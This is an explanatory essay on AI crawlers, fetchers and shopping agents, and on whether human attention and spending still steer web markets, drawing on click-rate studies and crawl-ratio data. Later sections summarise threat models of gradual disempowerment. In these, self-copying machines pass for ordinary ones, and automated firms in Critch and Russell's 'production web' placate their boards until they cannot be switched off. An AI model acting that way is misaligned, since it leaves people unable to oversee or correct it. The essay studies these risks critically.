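# The machine-facing web and the question of whether human attention still steers it

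## What is the machine-facing web, and what would decoupling from human attention mean?

The machine-facing web is the part of the World Wide Web that mainly software, not people, reads, uses or pays for, together with the pages that site owners design for software. It has no clear border, since the same shop page may serve both a person and a program that collects prices. Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards an Agent-First Web* that the web's builders assumed a human reader for three decades. HTML, the language of web pages, lays out text for human eyes, advertisers pay for human views and clicks, and puzzles called CAPTCHAs tell people from programs. Software now makes a large share of page requests, writes a good deal of new web text, and has begun to place orders for people.

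None of that settles whether people still steer the web. Here, people steer the web if what they want can change what it offers, whether or not they look at the pages themselves. Diners steer a restaurant's menu in this sense without seeing the kitchen's accounts. To find out whether something similar is true of a web full of machine visitors, we first need to know what those visitors are and whom they act for.

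### What a page request records

A visit to a web page is an exchange between two programs. The client, usually a browser when a person is at the keyboard, connects to a server and sends a request that names the page. The server sends back a code for success or failure and, if the request succeeds, the page. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard that governs these messages, gives the example of a client requesting a file named hello.txt. The request has four lines, which name the file, the client program, the site and the preferred languages. The response contains a success code, a few dates and other details, and a 51-byte greeting.

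Neither message records whether anyone read the greeting. The client in the example is curl, a command-line tool, which could have saved the file to disk without anyone opening it. Engineers call any program that starts a request a "user agent", even though, as Fielding warns, no human user need be present at the time. Browsers make up only a small percentage of such programs; the others include crawlers, light bulbs and billboard screens. A page request therefore shows that a program fetched the page, but not whether a person read it. The client also supplies its own name, so a server's log will be wrong if the client gives a false one. Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, report that site owners have found it much harder to tell AI visitors from people since AI software learned to operate an ordinary browser.

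### The kinds of automated visitor

Crawlers fetch pages in bulk, without a particular user waiting for the result. A search crawler follows links from page to page and stores what it finds in an index, which a search engine later uses to answer queries. *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, a standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, uses this kind of crawler as its example of an "automated client". A training crawler collects pages as material for an AI model. *Your site, your rules*, a July 2026 post by Lee and Becker for the network company Cloudflare, distinguishes the two by how the pages are used. In its account, a search index exists to answer questions about the site, and the owner can expect visitors or some other return, while training permanently absorbs the text into the model.

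A fetcher opens a page when somebody asks an AI assistant a question, so that the assistant can answer it. OpenAI uses separate programs for search (OAI-SearchBot), training (GPTBot), and fetches triggered by a user's question (ChatGPT-User). Besides opening pages, an agent that acts also clicks and fills in forms, and it may make payments. Google introduced an agent of this kind, called Google-Agent, in March 2026, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Adds Google-Agent User Agent* (2026).

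Fetchers and acting agents are normally acting for a person when they visit a page, and traffic data offers modest evidence of this. In 2025 Cloudflare found a clear daily cycle in requests from ChatGPT-User, while training crawls were erratic and showed no visible cycle. A daily cycle is what one would expect if each fetch answers somebody's question, though a timer could also produce one.

The companies that run these programs rely on the same distinction. Through a file called robots.txt, a site owner can ask crawlers to leave certain pages alone. Google's user-triggered fetchers generally ignore that file because a user requested the page, and OpenAI tells site owners that the file may not apply to ChatGPT-User. In effect, both companies treat the fetch as the user's own act. Site owners often disagree, since an agent can serve its user faithfully and still be worthless to a site that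 earns its money from views. Customers of Akamai, another network company, block or slow ChatGPT-User far more than they do OpenAI's two crawlers. Cloudflare announced that from 15 September 2026, sites new to its network would by default block agents and training crawlers, but not search crawlers, on any page with an advertisement. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement is a sign that the owner meant a person to see the page.

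These kinds overlap. Googlebot crawls for both search and training. Cloudflare puts software that goes through a checkout in a separate class, "Transact", so one shopping agent may fall into two classes within a minute. Any single figure for "bots" includes both programs that have someone waiting for them and programs that don't.

### Agents and their principals

The term "AI agent" has no settled meaning. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) presents two current company definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic's definition concerns language models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". Only OpenAI's definition mentions someone the agent works for. Drawing on both, we can define an AI agent as software built on an AI model that takes a goal in ordinary language and carries out several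 steps toward it, such as browsing or buying. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal.

Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in *The Coasean Singularity?*, count firms and platforms as principals as well as shoppers, so a shop's sales agent has a principal just as the customer's agent does. An agent can also take its instructions from another agent. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define an agent's user as whoever issues the initial request, "human or AI". In their example, a chatbot that passes a medical question to a specialist agent becomes that agent's user. It is usually easy to find the principal by following the chain of requests back to a person or organisation. In a closed loop, machines would produce for machines and no person's wants would play a part, so following the chain back would not lead to a principal.

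Programs fetched pages and placed orders long before there were language models, but agents leave more to be decided while they run. Pattison and colleagues describe the older scrapers as fairly dumb, deterministic programs with a single function. Take a script that checks one shop each morning for one model of kettle and buys it if the price falls below $30. Its author chose the shop, the model and the threshold in advance, so nothing is left to decide when it runs. An agent told to "get me a decent kettle for under $40" has to settle what decent means, where to look, and whether a longer guarantee makes up for a worse spout. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) cites a far looser instruction, which is to make $1 million on a retail platform within a few months, starting from $100,000.

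The looser the principal's instruction, the more choices it leaves to the agent. Shahidi and colleagues see two ways this can go wrong. The principal may be unable to state every preference, or to state them consistently, and the agent may misread the preferences the principal does state. Neither problem can arise in quite this form with the $30 script, because it does exactly what its author wrote.

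### Three senses of decoupling

For most of the web's history, the same person looked at a page, decided what to do and wanted the result. Software can separate these roles. Attention decoupling means that people no longer look at the pages or offers involved in an activity. Decision decoupling means that they no longer make or approve the choices involved. Purpose decoupling, the strongest of the three and the one that bears on risk, means that the activity is no longer guided by anything people want.

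People can still make decisions when their attention is no longer on the websites themselves. *Who Are We Recommending To?* (Abdollahpouri, Kretschman and colleagues, 2026) describes a large middle region of choices in which an agent draws up a shortlist and a person picks from it. A family's health insurance is one of its examples. The family still chooses the plan, though it may never open an insurer's website.

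An agent can make decisions for a user and still serve the user's purpose. Abdollahpouri and colleagues put reordering the usual printer paper at the far end of the same spectrum, where the agent can compare, decide and pay alone, and the user still gets the paper they wanted. The missing attention may not even be a loss, since hardly anyone enjoys watching an agent compile price lists for gas grills, as Shahidi and colleagues remark.

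The three kinds of decoupling do not have to happen in order. Feng and colleagues rank agents by the role left to the user, from operator through collaborator, consultant and approver to observer. An observer can watch every page the agent visits without deciding anything, and an approver can accept a purchase without having seen any of the offers. They also argue that autonomy is a design choice separate from capability, because a developer can make a very capable agent ask before every step. Decision decoupling therefore doesn't follow automatically from better models. Their scale rightly leaves out purpose, because an agent that never consults its user might still serve that user perfectly.

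An economic model by Ely and Szentes, summarised by Hadfield and Koh, shows one form that purpose decoupling could take. In the model, AI is a factor of production that can either make goods for people to consume or make copies of itself. Some "mutant" machines tend to multiply faster than one for one, and nobody can perfectly distinguish them from machines that work as intended, so prices fail to direct resources to the right machines. In every stable equilibrium, the mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero. The result depends on self-copying machines that pass for ordinary ones, and a shopping agent is not such a machine. Still, the model shows that an economy can remain active without serving any human wants, even if no machine intends that outcome.

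Hadfield and Koh also describe a milder route to purpose decoupling, which starts with ordinary delegation. An agent that buys for people will sometimes buy the wrong thing. If each buyer is too small to move prices, and the agents' errors are independent and average out to zero, prices still reflect what people want. But if many agents share a bias toward certain marketplaces, or a third party manipulates them, the errors add up and prices can drift away from what people want. Purpose decoupling in this sense is a matter of degree, and decision decoupling makes it possible.

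For text, Bandara and colleagues propose the term "epistemic recursion" for a process in which AI systems read AI-written pages to write more pages, and the web's content moves away from anything people have checked. Whether this is a closed loop depends on whether there are people at either end of the chain. If a person asked the question that started it, the chain still began with something a person wanted, even if the answer was poor.

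### One kettle, four arrangements

A small purchase shows how far the three can separate.

| Arrangement | Who looks at the offers | Who decides | Whose want the purchase serves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person browses some shops and buys a kettle | The person | The person | The person's |
| A person asks an assistant, clicks a link in its answer and buys | The assistant at many, the person at one or two | The person, from the assistant's shortlist | The person's |
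| A person tells an agent to buy a kettle for under $40 | The agent | The agent, within the person's limits | The person's, as far as the agent understood it |
| A reseller's agent orders 500 kettles from a supplier's agent on a demand forecast | The two agents | The two agents, under rules from each firm | The two firms', and future kettle buyers' if the forecast is right |

The shopper who browses has less control than the table suggests, because a shop's ranking decides which kettles she sees first. Pattison and colleagues argue more generally that agents should be compared with the existing systems for allocating attention, and that those systems were never neutral. If she instead asks an AI assistant and follows a link in its answer, her visit to the shop is called an AI-referred visit. She still chooses a kettle, but only from those the assistant included, and she won't know which ones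 it left out.

The purchase under $40 is an agent-placed order, one that the agent itself fills in and submits. One could say she approved it under the web's own technical standard, since Fielding allows a user to confirm an automated action through settings chosen in advance. Yet she approved only a budget, not this particular kettle, so it seems right to call this decision decoupling, at least for the choice of model. The purchase still serves her purpose well enough. If the kettle leaks, she can return it, and next time she can word the instruction better or use another agent. A kettle is also an easy case. Abdollahpouri and colleagues expect delegation to work best where people can state their preferences, software can check the outcome and little is at stake. Software can check capacity and price, but it has more trouble judging whether the kettle will look right in the kitchen.

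The reseller's order most resembles an economy without people, because nobody looks at the 500 kettles or approves the purchase. But if people went off electric kettles, the stock would sit in a warehouse, the reseller would lose money, the forecast would drop and the agent would order fewer. What people want still affects the order, though late and through sales figures. If the forecast were based on other agents' orders, and theirs on this agent's, orders could grow for some time without households buying the kettles. Losses would presumably stop that growth unless the machines' side of the trade could somehow pay for itself, so decoupling from human demand depends largely on whether it could.

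Even a pointless trade in kettles might make money for an owner, and an owner's wish for profit is a human want. On the strict definition, then, purpose decoupling has not occurred as long as anyone is getting what they want from the activity. An economy that served only a handful of owners would be a serious but separate problem. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) also distinguishes the two, noting that existing debate often concerns the concentration of power in a small group of people and adding the possibility that a great deal of power passes to AI systems themselves.

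### Which of the three is happening?

The gradual disempowerment hypothesis is that people lose influence over the economy, culture and states step by step as AI replaces their participation in them. In the extreme case, Kulveit and colleagues imagine growth "increasingly disconnected from human needs and preferences", which is purpose decoupling on the largest scale. If the machine-facing web is an early case, purpose decoupling should be observable there.

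The evidence that is easiest to collect bears on the weakest sense of decoupling. Server logs record fetches, so they give a rough idea of how much of the web people no longer look at. Identifying decision decoupling requires records of who chose and who approved, which are mostly held by the companies that run agents and checkouts. Neither kind of record is enough to identify purpose decoupling. That would require observing whether offers, pages and prices change after people's wants do, how quickly, and through what channel.

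## How does human attention keep web markets responsive to people?

For most of the web's history, people have influenced what sites offer mainly through their attention. A site owner can see which pages a visitor opens, how long she stays and whether she comes back, which suggests what she wants. Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, argued in a 1971 essay that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention" (discussed in Conversable Economist, 2015). Because readers have limited time and many pages to choose from, publishers have to compete for their attention by finding out what they will make time for.

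### From a click to a changed page

Suppose a woman searches for a quiet kettle. She skips the first two results, opens the third, reads for four minutes and buys the kettle it recommends. The search company can see which result she chose, and if thousands of people choose the same one, it has a reason to move that page up. The review site's publisher can see that she stayed. The shop knows she bought the kettle, and will learn if she returns it or complains about the noise.

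Advertisers respond to the same behaviour. Search engines typically sell advertising space by auction and weigh each bid by the chance of a click. If a kettle maker offers $2 per click and one in a hundred viewers clicks, each showing of its ad is worth 2 cents to the search company. A rival that offers $1 per click but draws three clicks per hundred viewers wins, because each showing of its ad is worth 3 cents. Site owners also run A/B tests, in which they show each visitor one of two versions of a page at random and keep the version that does better on a measure such as purchases.

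Social media companies apply the method to every item in a feed. In April 2023, Twitter's ranking algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including replies, retweets and lingering for two minutes or more (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*). Platforms then use A/B tests to pick the algorithms that keep users coming back.

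Investment follows attention more slowly. Business Insider's search traffic fell by 55% between April 2022 and April 2025, and the company cut 21% of its staff, according to UCLA Anderson Review. One weakness of this feedback loop is that a lost click has the same effect on the newsroom's budget whether people no longer want the article or just got the answer somewhere else.

### The publisher's arithmetic

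For a site that lives on advertising, income follows a short formula:

revenue = visits × advertisements per visit × price per advertisement

Suppose the kettle reviewer gets 100,000 visits a month, shows four advertisements on each visit and earns one cent per advertisement. (The numbers in this example are illustrative.) That makes $4,000 a month, and if testing kettles and running the site costs $3,000, the reviewer can carry on. If software then does the reading for 40% of those visitors, the reviewer can lose income through fewer visits, fewer advertisements shown per visit or lower earnings per advertisement.

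| What happens | Visits in the log | Advertisements per visit | Price per advertisement | Monthly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People make all the visits | 100,000 | 4 | 1 cent | $4,000 |
| A search page answers 40% of the visitors, who never arrive | 60,000 | 4 | 1 cent | $2,400 |
| Agents make 40% of the visits and load no advertisements | 100,000 | 2.4 on average | 1 cent | $2,400 |
| Agents make 40% of the visits and load the advertisements, and advertisers cut their bids to match | 100,000 | 4 | 0.6 cents | $2,400 |

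In all three cases the site now loses $600 a month, although in the last two it logs as many visits as before. The last case could also hurt sites with no machine readers, because an advertiser that can't tell which sites the agents visit would sensibly bid less everywhere.

Financial analysts at Bernstein conclude that "the internet will go dark" if agents become truly useful. Al-Sibai, in *Analysts Warn That If AI Agents Succeed, the "Internet Will Go Dark"*, argues that if people have agents summarise newspapers, nobody sees the advertisements that pay for the reporting. This conclusion follows for sites that depend on advertising, but less clearly for shops, which earn their money from orders.

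Visits also have benefits that the formula leaves out. Agarwal and Sen, two economists who study search, point out that visits help a publisher turn occasional readers into subscribers and learn what its audience likes. Cloudflare adds the ego boost of knowing that somebody cares about what you made, which probably matters a good deal to people who write without pay.

### How often people still click

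Since 2024, Google has placed AI Overviews, summaries written by an AI model, at the top of many search pages. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) is based on the browsing records of 900 US adults in March 2025. These adults clicked an ordinary result in 15% of visits to pages without a summary, compared with 8% of visits to pages with one. They clicked a source inside the summary in only 1% of visits to pages that had one.

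Those figures alone don't prove that the summaries made people click less. Google showed a summary for 53% of searches of ten words or more, but for only 8% of searches of one or two words. Long searches are often questions that a sentence or two can settle, so people might have clicked less on those pages even without a summary. In *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the same data, controlling for the length and form of the search and for each person's habits. The gap in clicking remained, though they avoided calling it causal.

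An experiment has since removed most of the doubt about whether AI Overviews reduce clicks to outside sites. For *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), Agarwal and Sen recruited 1,065 US adults, who installed a browser extension for two weeks. In one randomly chosen group, the extension deleted every AI Overview and moved the other results up so that the page looked normal. *No Cure Without Evidence?* (Radsch, 2026) reports that on searches that triggered an Overview, people who saw it made 0.37 clicks to outside sites per search, about 40% fewer than the 0.62 made by people who didn't. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups clicked equally often, as expected if the summaries caused the difference.

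Overviews appeared on about 41% of searches. If the other searches produce clicks at a similar rate, the loss across all searches is closer to a sixth than to 40%.

More surprisingly, people who had the summaries did not rate their searches any better than people who had lost them. Wang, Gleason and colleagues reported the same two findings from a second experiment, whose title Lazuk (2026) quotes in *Examining New Research* as saying that AI in search "reduces publisher referrals without improving user experience". Still, a survey at the end of two weeks could easily miss a saving of ten seconds per search, and Agarwal and Sen studied fairly active users on desktop computers.

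Individual sites have fared very differently. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared English Wikipedia articles with the German and French versions of the same articles, whose readers mostly lived where Google had not yet introduced Overviews by default. The English articles lost about 5% of their search visits, or about 100 million visits a month. The effect on American readers was probably larger, since they account for only about 40% of the English edition's traffic. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *Publishers report traffic losses as Google expands AI search*, reports that the owner of the Daily Mail, which has a stake in the outcome, told the British competition regulator that its click rates had fallen by as much as 89%. Southern (2026), in *Google's AI Features Sent One Site An Estimated 21% Of Its Clicks*, describes a site that opted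 out of those features to measure their effect and estimated that they had been sending it 21% of its clicks.

AI didn't start this trend. SparkToro's *Less than One third of Google Searches Still Send a Click* (2026) reports that about 45% of Google searches ended without a click ten years ago, 60% did in 2024, and 68% did in early 2026. These figures come from three different user panels, so the exact size of each increase is uncertain. Google maintains that total clicks are stable. As Search Engine Journal points out, that could be true even while clicks per search fall, if people search more, but Google has published no data to support it. Agarwal and Sen found that Overviews did not change how often people searched.

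Chatbots send fewer people to other websites than search engines do. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) used US desktop records from October 2024 to July 2025 and found that 5.4% of ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside site, compared with 31.1% of Google queries. The comparison is rough because it sets sessions against queries, and many ChatGPT sessions don't require the web. Visits from ChatGPT also went less often to ad-funded sites and more often to reference and technical sites.

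In most of these cases a person is still paying attention, but to the summary instead of the publisher's page. Google can see her question and what she does next. It also keeps its advertising income, since Agarwal and Sen found no change in clicks on advertisements. The publisher decides whether to update the page but sees none of this activity. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan warn that publishers may then have less reason to maintain the pages the summaries depend on, which would make the summaries worse.

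### Pages crawled for each visitor sent back

Publishers often complain about the ratio of pages a company takes to visitors it sends back. Cloudflare calculates this ratio by dividing the number of page requests from a company's crawlers and fetchers by the number of page requests whose Referer header names that company's site as the place the visitor came from. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) reports that Anthropic's ratio reached 500,000 to 1 at times in 2025. The 2026 values below come from the *GEO Data Report, October 2026* (2026) by SEOmator, a search-optimisation company, which compiles Cloudflare's monthly data.

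| Company | January 2026 | July 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 47,778 | 1,913 | 484 |
| OpenAI | 1,308 | 255 | 782 |
| Perplexity | 111 | 295 | 4,049 |
| Google | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.8 |

Anthropic's crawl-to-referral ratio fell about a hundredfold in nine months, which SEOmator attributes mainly to Anthropic's assistant, Claude, sending more people to the sites it cites. Perplexity's ratio rose because its crawling grew much faster than its referrals. OpenAI's ratio jumped in October mostly because ChatGPT's links largely stopped passing on the label that Cloudflare uses to count referrals. But visits from ChatGPT to SEOmator's own site, which identifies them by a tag in the link, rose by 48% that month.

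Belson reports that in 2025 Google's ratio rose from about 3 to 30 by April and was back at 3 by mid-July, though it has been steady in 2026. People's interest in websites is very unlikely to have changed tenfold and back in half a year, so the ratio is a poor measure of lost attention, though it is a fair measure of how one-sided the exchange is between a site and an AI company. A training crawler that fetches 10,000 pages does not by itself take away any readers. Click rates are better evidence of lost attention.

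### Does attention follow what people want?

Losing human attention would clearly be bad if attention accurately reflected what people want. Milli and colleagues tested whether it does on Twitter in February 2023, with 806 US users. A browser extension saved the first ten tweets that the engagement algorithm would have shown each person, and the researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about each tweet, in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

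Overall, users liked the algorithm's choices very slightly more, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much answers vary from tweet to tweet), but they liked its choices of political tweets less, by 0.18. The tweets it chose were also angrier, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more hostile to the other political side, by 0.24. Yet Twitter's tests had shown that people spent more time on the site when the algorithm chose. In politics, at least, the company was getting more attention by showing users tweets they said they would rather not see.

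Survey answers are not necessarily a truer measure of what people want than clicks, since people may describe themselves as more high-minded readers than they are. When Milli and colleagues rebuilt each feed from the ten tweets the person had rated highest, anger and partisanship fell, but partisanship fell almost entirely because tweets from political opponents disappeared. The study also had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, took one snapshot of each feed, and drew on a group that was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general. It does establish that surveys and clicks give different results, and that a company that optimises for one will not automatically get the other.

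Later studies have mostly examined whether feeds could run on something other than engagement. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) had young American adults design news feeds for imaginary users, and found ranking by stated preference a promising complement to ranking by engagement. It attributes the gap between the two kinds of preference partly to platforms' economic incentives and to how little control users have. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), a language model labelled the values expressed in tweets, and the researchers re-ranked people's own feeds to favour a chosen value. In a preregistered test, the new feeds were recognisably different from the engagement feed. *Compass* (2026) is a field study of video feeds that follow users' lists of what to see more of and what to avoid, but its 15 participants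 are too few to settle whether most people would want such a feed.

Attention is an imperfect measure of what people want, so losing it could help them as well as harm them. An agent that fetches the news doesn't get angry, and its user can tell it to leave out inflammatory stories. If enough people did that, angry headlines would earn less. But browsing is also one way people find out what they want, so their clicks can reveal preferences they wouldn't have thought to put in an instruction. Someone who asked for a quiet kettle may stop at a red one and discover that she cares about colour.

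### Signals that don't need anyone to look

Several signals would still reach sellers if agents did all the looking. Payment is the strongest because it costs the buyer money, though it reflects a choice among only the offers the agent considered. Returns show that a purchase disappointed the buyer, but they come late, and few people will send back a $5 spatula. Cancelled subscriptions work similarly if somebody notices the charge. Complaints give the most precise account of what went wrong, but only a minority of buyers make them. Buyers can also rate the agent itself, but the rating goes to the company that runs it. A seller learns from that rating only if the company passes it on or the agent starts buying from someone else.

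Nearly all of these signals depend on a purchase. A woman whose kettle leaks can send it back, but if her assistant summarizes a careless kettle review for her, she has paid the reviewer nothing, has no subscription to cancel, and may never learn the name of the site. AI companies could pay publishers for the pages their models use. Agarwal and Sen expect such payments to replace some of the lost advertising money, but not what publishers learn from having readers.

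## Why might this be an early sign of human disempowerment?

A review site that loses its readers has much less reason to please them. Kulveit and colleagues fear that something similar could happen to whole economies, cultures and governments, which now have to take account of people because they can't run without them. The web is only a small part of the society their argument covers, and whether it is an early case depends on how many steps of the argument it matches.

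### Why systems serve people, and why they might stop

Economies, cultures and states give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will. People influence them deliberately by voting, striking, boycotting companies and choosing what to buy. People also influence them without intending to, because firms need healthy, trained and willing workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. Both therefore have reason to keep people reasonably well off, whatever their leaders think of them. Kulveit and colleagues think we underrate this unintended influence because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

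In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP, the value of everything the country produces in a year, and payment for labour makes up about 60%. So households buy most of what the economy makes and also do much of the work of making it. Most households can spend money only because somebody in them earns it. A woman can buy a coffee because farmers, shippers and baristas find it worthwhile to supply one, and she can pay for it because she does something that others pay for.

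AI could break that link. Earlier machines took over particular tasks and left people with others. A calculator did the arithmetic, but somebody still had to know what to calculate. If AI can do nearly all mental work, including deciding what needs doing, employers may have little left to hire people for. Competition would speed this up, because a firm that has people check every decision is slower and more expensive than one that doesn't. Workers and firms might stop investing in a skill even before machines have mastered it, which would make replacement more likely.

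When a system needs people less, they lose influence over it. A strike doesn't threaten an employer that no longer needs the workers, and a boycott by people without wages loses a company little revenue. The system may then gradually stop doing what people want. Where it already rewards something harmful, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people did. The damage can also spread from one system to another. An industry can spend its profits on lobbying, and a state funded by taxes on AI companies depends less on its citizens, as some oil-funded states do. In the worst case, people can no longer control resources or influence their own future.

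The argument doesn't require an AI system that seeks power or disobeys its owner, so it could apply even to an ordinary shopping agent. But a system that comes to need people less doesn't automatically drift away from what they want. When robots take over the welding in a car factory, the factory still has to make cars that drivers want, because drivers still buy them. The argument holds only if people lose their influence as buyers as well as workers.

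### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People's share of economic influence could shrink even if they keep their wealth, and they may even grow richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, because AI systems outbid them for land and energy or because firms no longer find it worthwhile to make things for them.

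Suppose an economy produces $100 of output, and households direct $70 of it through their spending. Output then grows tenfold, to $1,000, while household spending doubles to $140. At unchanged prices, people can buy twice as much as before but direct only 14% of the economy, so their disempowerment is relative. If demand from AI companies then tripled the price of everything households buy, their $140 would buy less than their $70 once did, and the disempowerment would be absolute.

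The paper compares the possible future of human culture with the present situation of Indigenous peoples in North America. Many of their artists now have better tools and a wider audience than ever, yet their cultures are marginal in the countries around them. Human culture as a whole might likewise flourish while AI produces most of the culture in circulation.

A falling human share of web activity would be evidence of relative disempowerment at most. It might not even be that, since the share can fall because machines have added activity that people never did and don't miss.

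### Two earlier versions of the worry

*What failure looks like* (2019), by the AI researcher Paul Christiano, describes a catastrophe without a sudden takeover. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice has no quick measure of success. Machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to pursue but helps less with other goals, so society may increasingly pursue substitutes for what it wants, such as fewer reported crimes instead of fewer crimes. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* expresses doubt that this is likely enough to worry about, but describes the danger as optimising easy goals well past the point where they match what people want.

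Twitter's engagement ranking is an example from the web of optimising for the wrong measure. It held people's attention partly with political tweets they said they would rather not see. Those users were looking at every tweet, so this problem can evidently occur while people are still paying attention. Finding more of it on the web would not by itself support the argument about disempowerment.

*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023) describes a hypothetical "production web", a network of companies with no particular connection to the World Wide Web. Companies adopt software that helps managers, then software that replaces them. Fully automated companies close deals faster than others and prefer to trade with one another. Eventually a group of them in materials, construction, utilities, freight and robotic manufacturing can supply everything the group needs. For some time they also sell many cheap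 goods to the rest of the world, and most people's lives improve.

In Critch and Russell's scenario, the companies pursue a mixture of profit, size, market share and status, goals their software learned by imitating human executives. As the companies stop needing human workers or customers, they lose any commercial reason to look after people and begin to use up farmland and drinking water. By then even their boards can't tell whether the companies are serving people or merely placating them, and everybody depends on them too much to switch them off. Critch and Russell compare this to ants that feed on acacia trees until they can digest nothing else, and end up guarding the trees.

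The story is fiction, and its companies must produce their own materials, power and machines. Shopping agents and crawlers are far from doing this. They run on chips and electricity that AI companies buy with money from customers and investors. The web could show an earlier step in the story, in which automated firms prefer to deal with other automated firms because it is quicker. If agents ordered from whichever shops responded to software fastest, a shop with better kettles could lose business because its website was slower, even though no buyer cares about that.

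### How closely the web matches

Readers' attention plays a role on the web similar to that of labour in the wider economy. It gives a site funded by advertising a reason to please people, whatever its owner thinks of them. Orders and subscriptions are closer to influence that people exert deliberately.

| Step in the argument | Counterpart on the web | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| People influence systems deliberately | Orders, returns, cancelled subscriptions | Good |
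| Systems also need people's work and thought | Sites need writers, and readers who look at advertisements | Good for sites that live on advertising, weaker for shops |
| AI removes the need | AI writes pages, summarises them and shops for people | Partial, since somebody usually asked for the result |
| Systems drift away from what people want | Pages and offers would come to suit software and serve people worse | The open question |
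| Drift spreads to other systems | Changes on the web would weaken people's hold on politics or the rest of the economy | Speculative |
| People can no longer command resources | Web businesses would carry on without people's money | Poor |

Kulveit and colleagues come closest to describing the machine-facing web when they discuss culture. They expect AI systems that create and select material to favour whatever is easy for AI to understand and pass on. They add that as AI makes up more of the audience, human creators may cater mainly to it, somewhat as they now cater to the quirks of recommendation algorithms.

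That comparison makes the prediction more believable but also less alarming. A video maker studies the algorithm to reach viewers, and a kettle reviewer who rewrites her page so that an assistant will quote it presumably hopes somebody will read the quotation. Catering to machines becomes a problem when there is no human audience to reach through them, or when changes made for the machine make the page worse for the person who relies on it.

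The paper's own early example is a moody and sometimes hostile personality that called itself Sydney, which users of Microsoft's Bing Chat encountered in early 2023. They posted the conversations, newspapers covered them, and the text entered the training data of later models. Other companies' models would imitate Sydney after a few lines of prompting. The paper treats this as a piece of culture that spreads because machines reproduce it easily. But people made Sydney famous, and companies now adjust their products to keep it from appearing. The episode shows that machine-written text can return to machines through the web, though in this case it took a great deal of human attention.

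The web fits the argument badly in two respects. One is that people still hold the money. When an agent orders a $40 kettle, consumer spending rises by $40, as it would if the buyer had browsed for it herself. Agents could place every household order in the United States without changing the 70% figure. That figure therefore doesn't show who chose the kettle, but because people keep their buying power, delegated shopping differs from the loss that Kulveit and colleagues have in mind.

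Page requests don't measure output. Suppose one shopper opens three pages and buys a kettle, while another has an agent that opens 40 pages and buys the same kettle. Software made 40 of the 43 requests, or 93%, but both shoppers spent the same amount and got what they wanted. The paper's figures for spending and labour are shares of money, so a share of page requests can't be used in place of either.

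### If people still own everything

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, accepts that people may stop earning wages but argues that they would not all lose economic power, because somebody owns the machines. If AI systems earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems do earn wages, competition among cheap copies might push their wages down to the cost of running them, or governments could tax those wages. Owners could also use AI to invest on their behalf. This would probably make a small group extremely rich, which is different from everyone losing control. In culture, people with money would still choose what to watch and read.

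The notes offer a guess that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. They also argue that handing decisions to an AI that really serves people could be an improvement, because people often decide badly.

Kulveit replied that owning something on paper may not mean controlling it. For example, Britain's tax authority collects money in the King's name. It descends from 13th-century customs offices, when the king had a real say in how the money was raised and spent, but today he has almost none. Property rights also depend on a state that enforces them, so owners would be relying on an institution that might need them less and less. And culture shapes what buyers want, so AI-made culture may partly create the demand for itself.

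The example of the monarchy is weaker than it looks because English kings didn't lose their influence unnoticed. As another commenter pointed out, they lost their powers through rebellion and the threat of it, and Charles I was executed. Kulveit's point about property is stronger, though it concerns a much later stage than the present one.

Concentration of power explains much of the change on the web without the more radical theory of human disempowerment. When Google's AI summaries replace visits to publishers, the publishers lose influence to a company that people run. Showing human disempowerment would require a case in which the owners and managers had also lost influence, perhaps because competition left them no real choice.

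### Would people let it happen?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) gives the most detailed criticism of gradual scenarios as a group. He argues that they treat technology as a force that acts on a mostly passive society. In his reading, they include only feedback that makes matters worse and leave out feedback that slows a technology down, such as strikes, new laws, hostile public opinion and revolt. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and Hollywood's writers struck in 2023 partly to get rules on the use of AI. He also expects outcomes to differ between countries, since the European Union, China and the United States have such different institutions, whereas Kulveit and colleagues describe a global and permanent loss of power.

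Some evidence from the web supports this criticism. Site owners have blocked AI crawlers and agents, and network companies have built tools to help them. An account of steady decline leaves out this kind of resistance. However, blocking mainly protects publishers' income, and it may not benefit a reader whose agent can't open a page.

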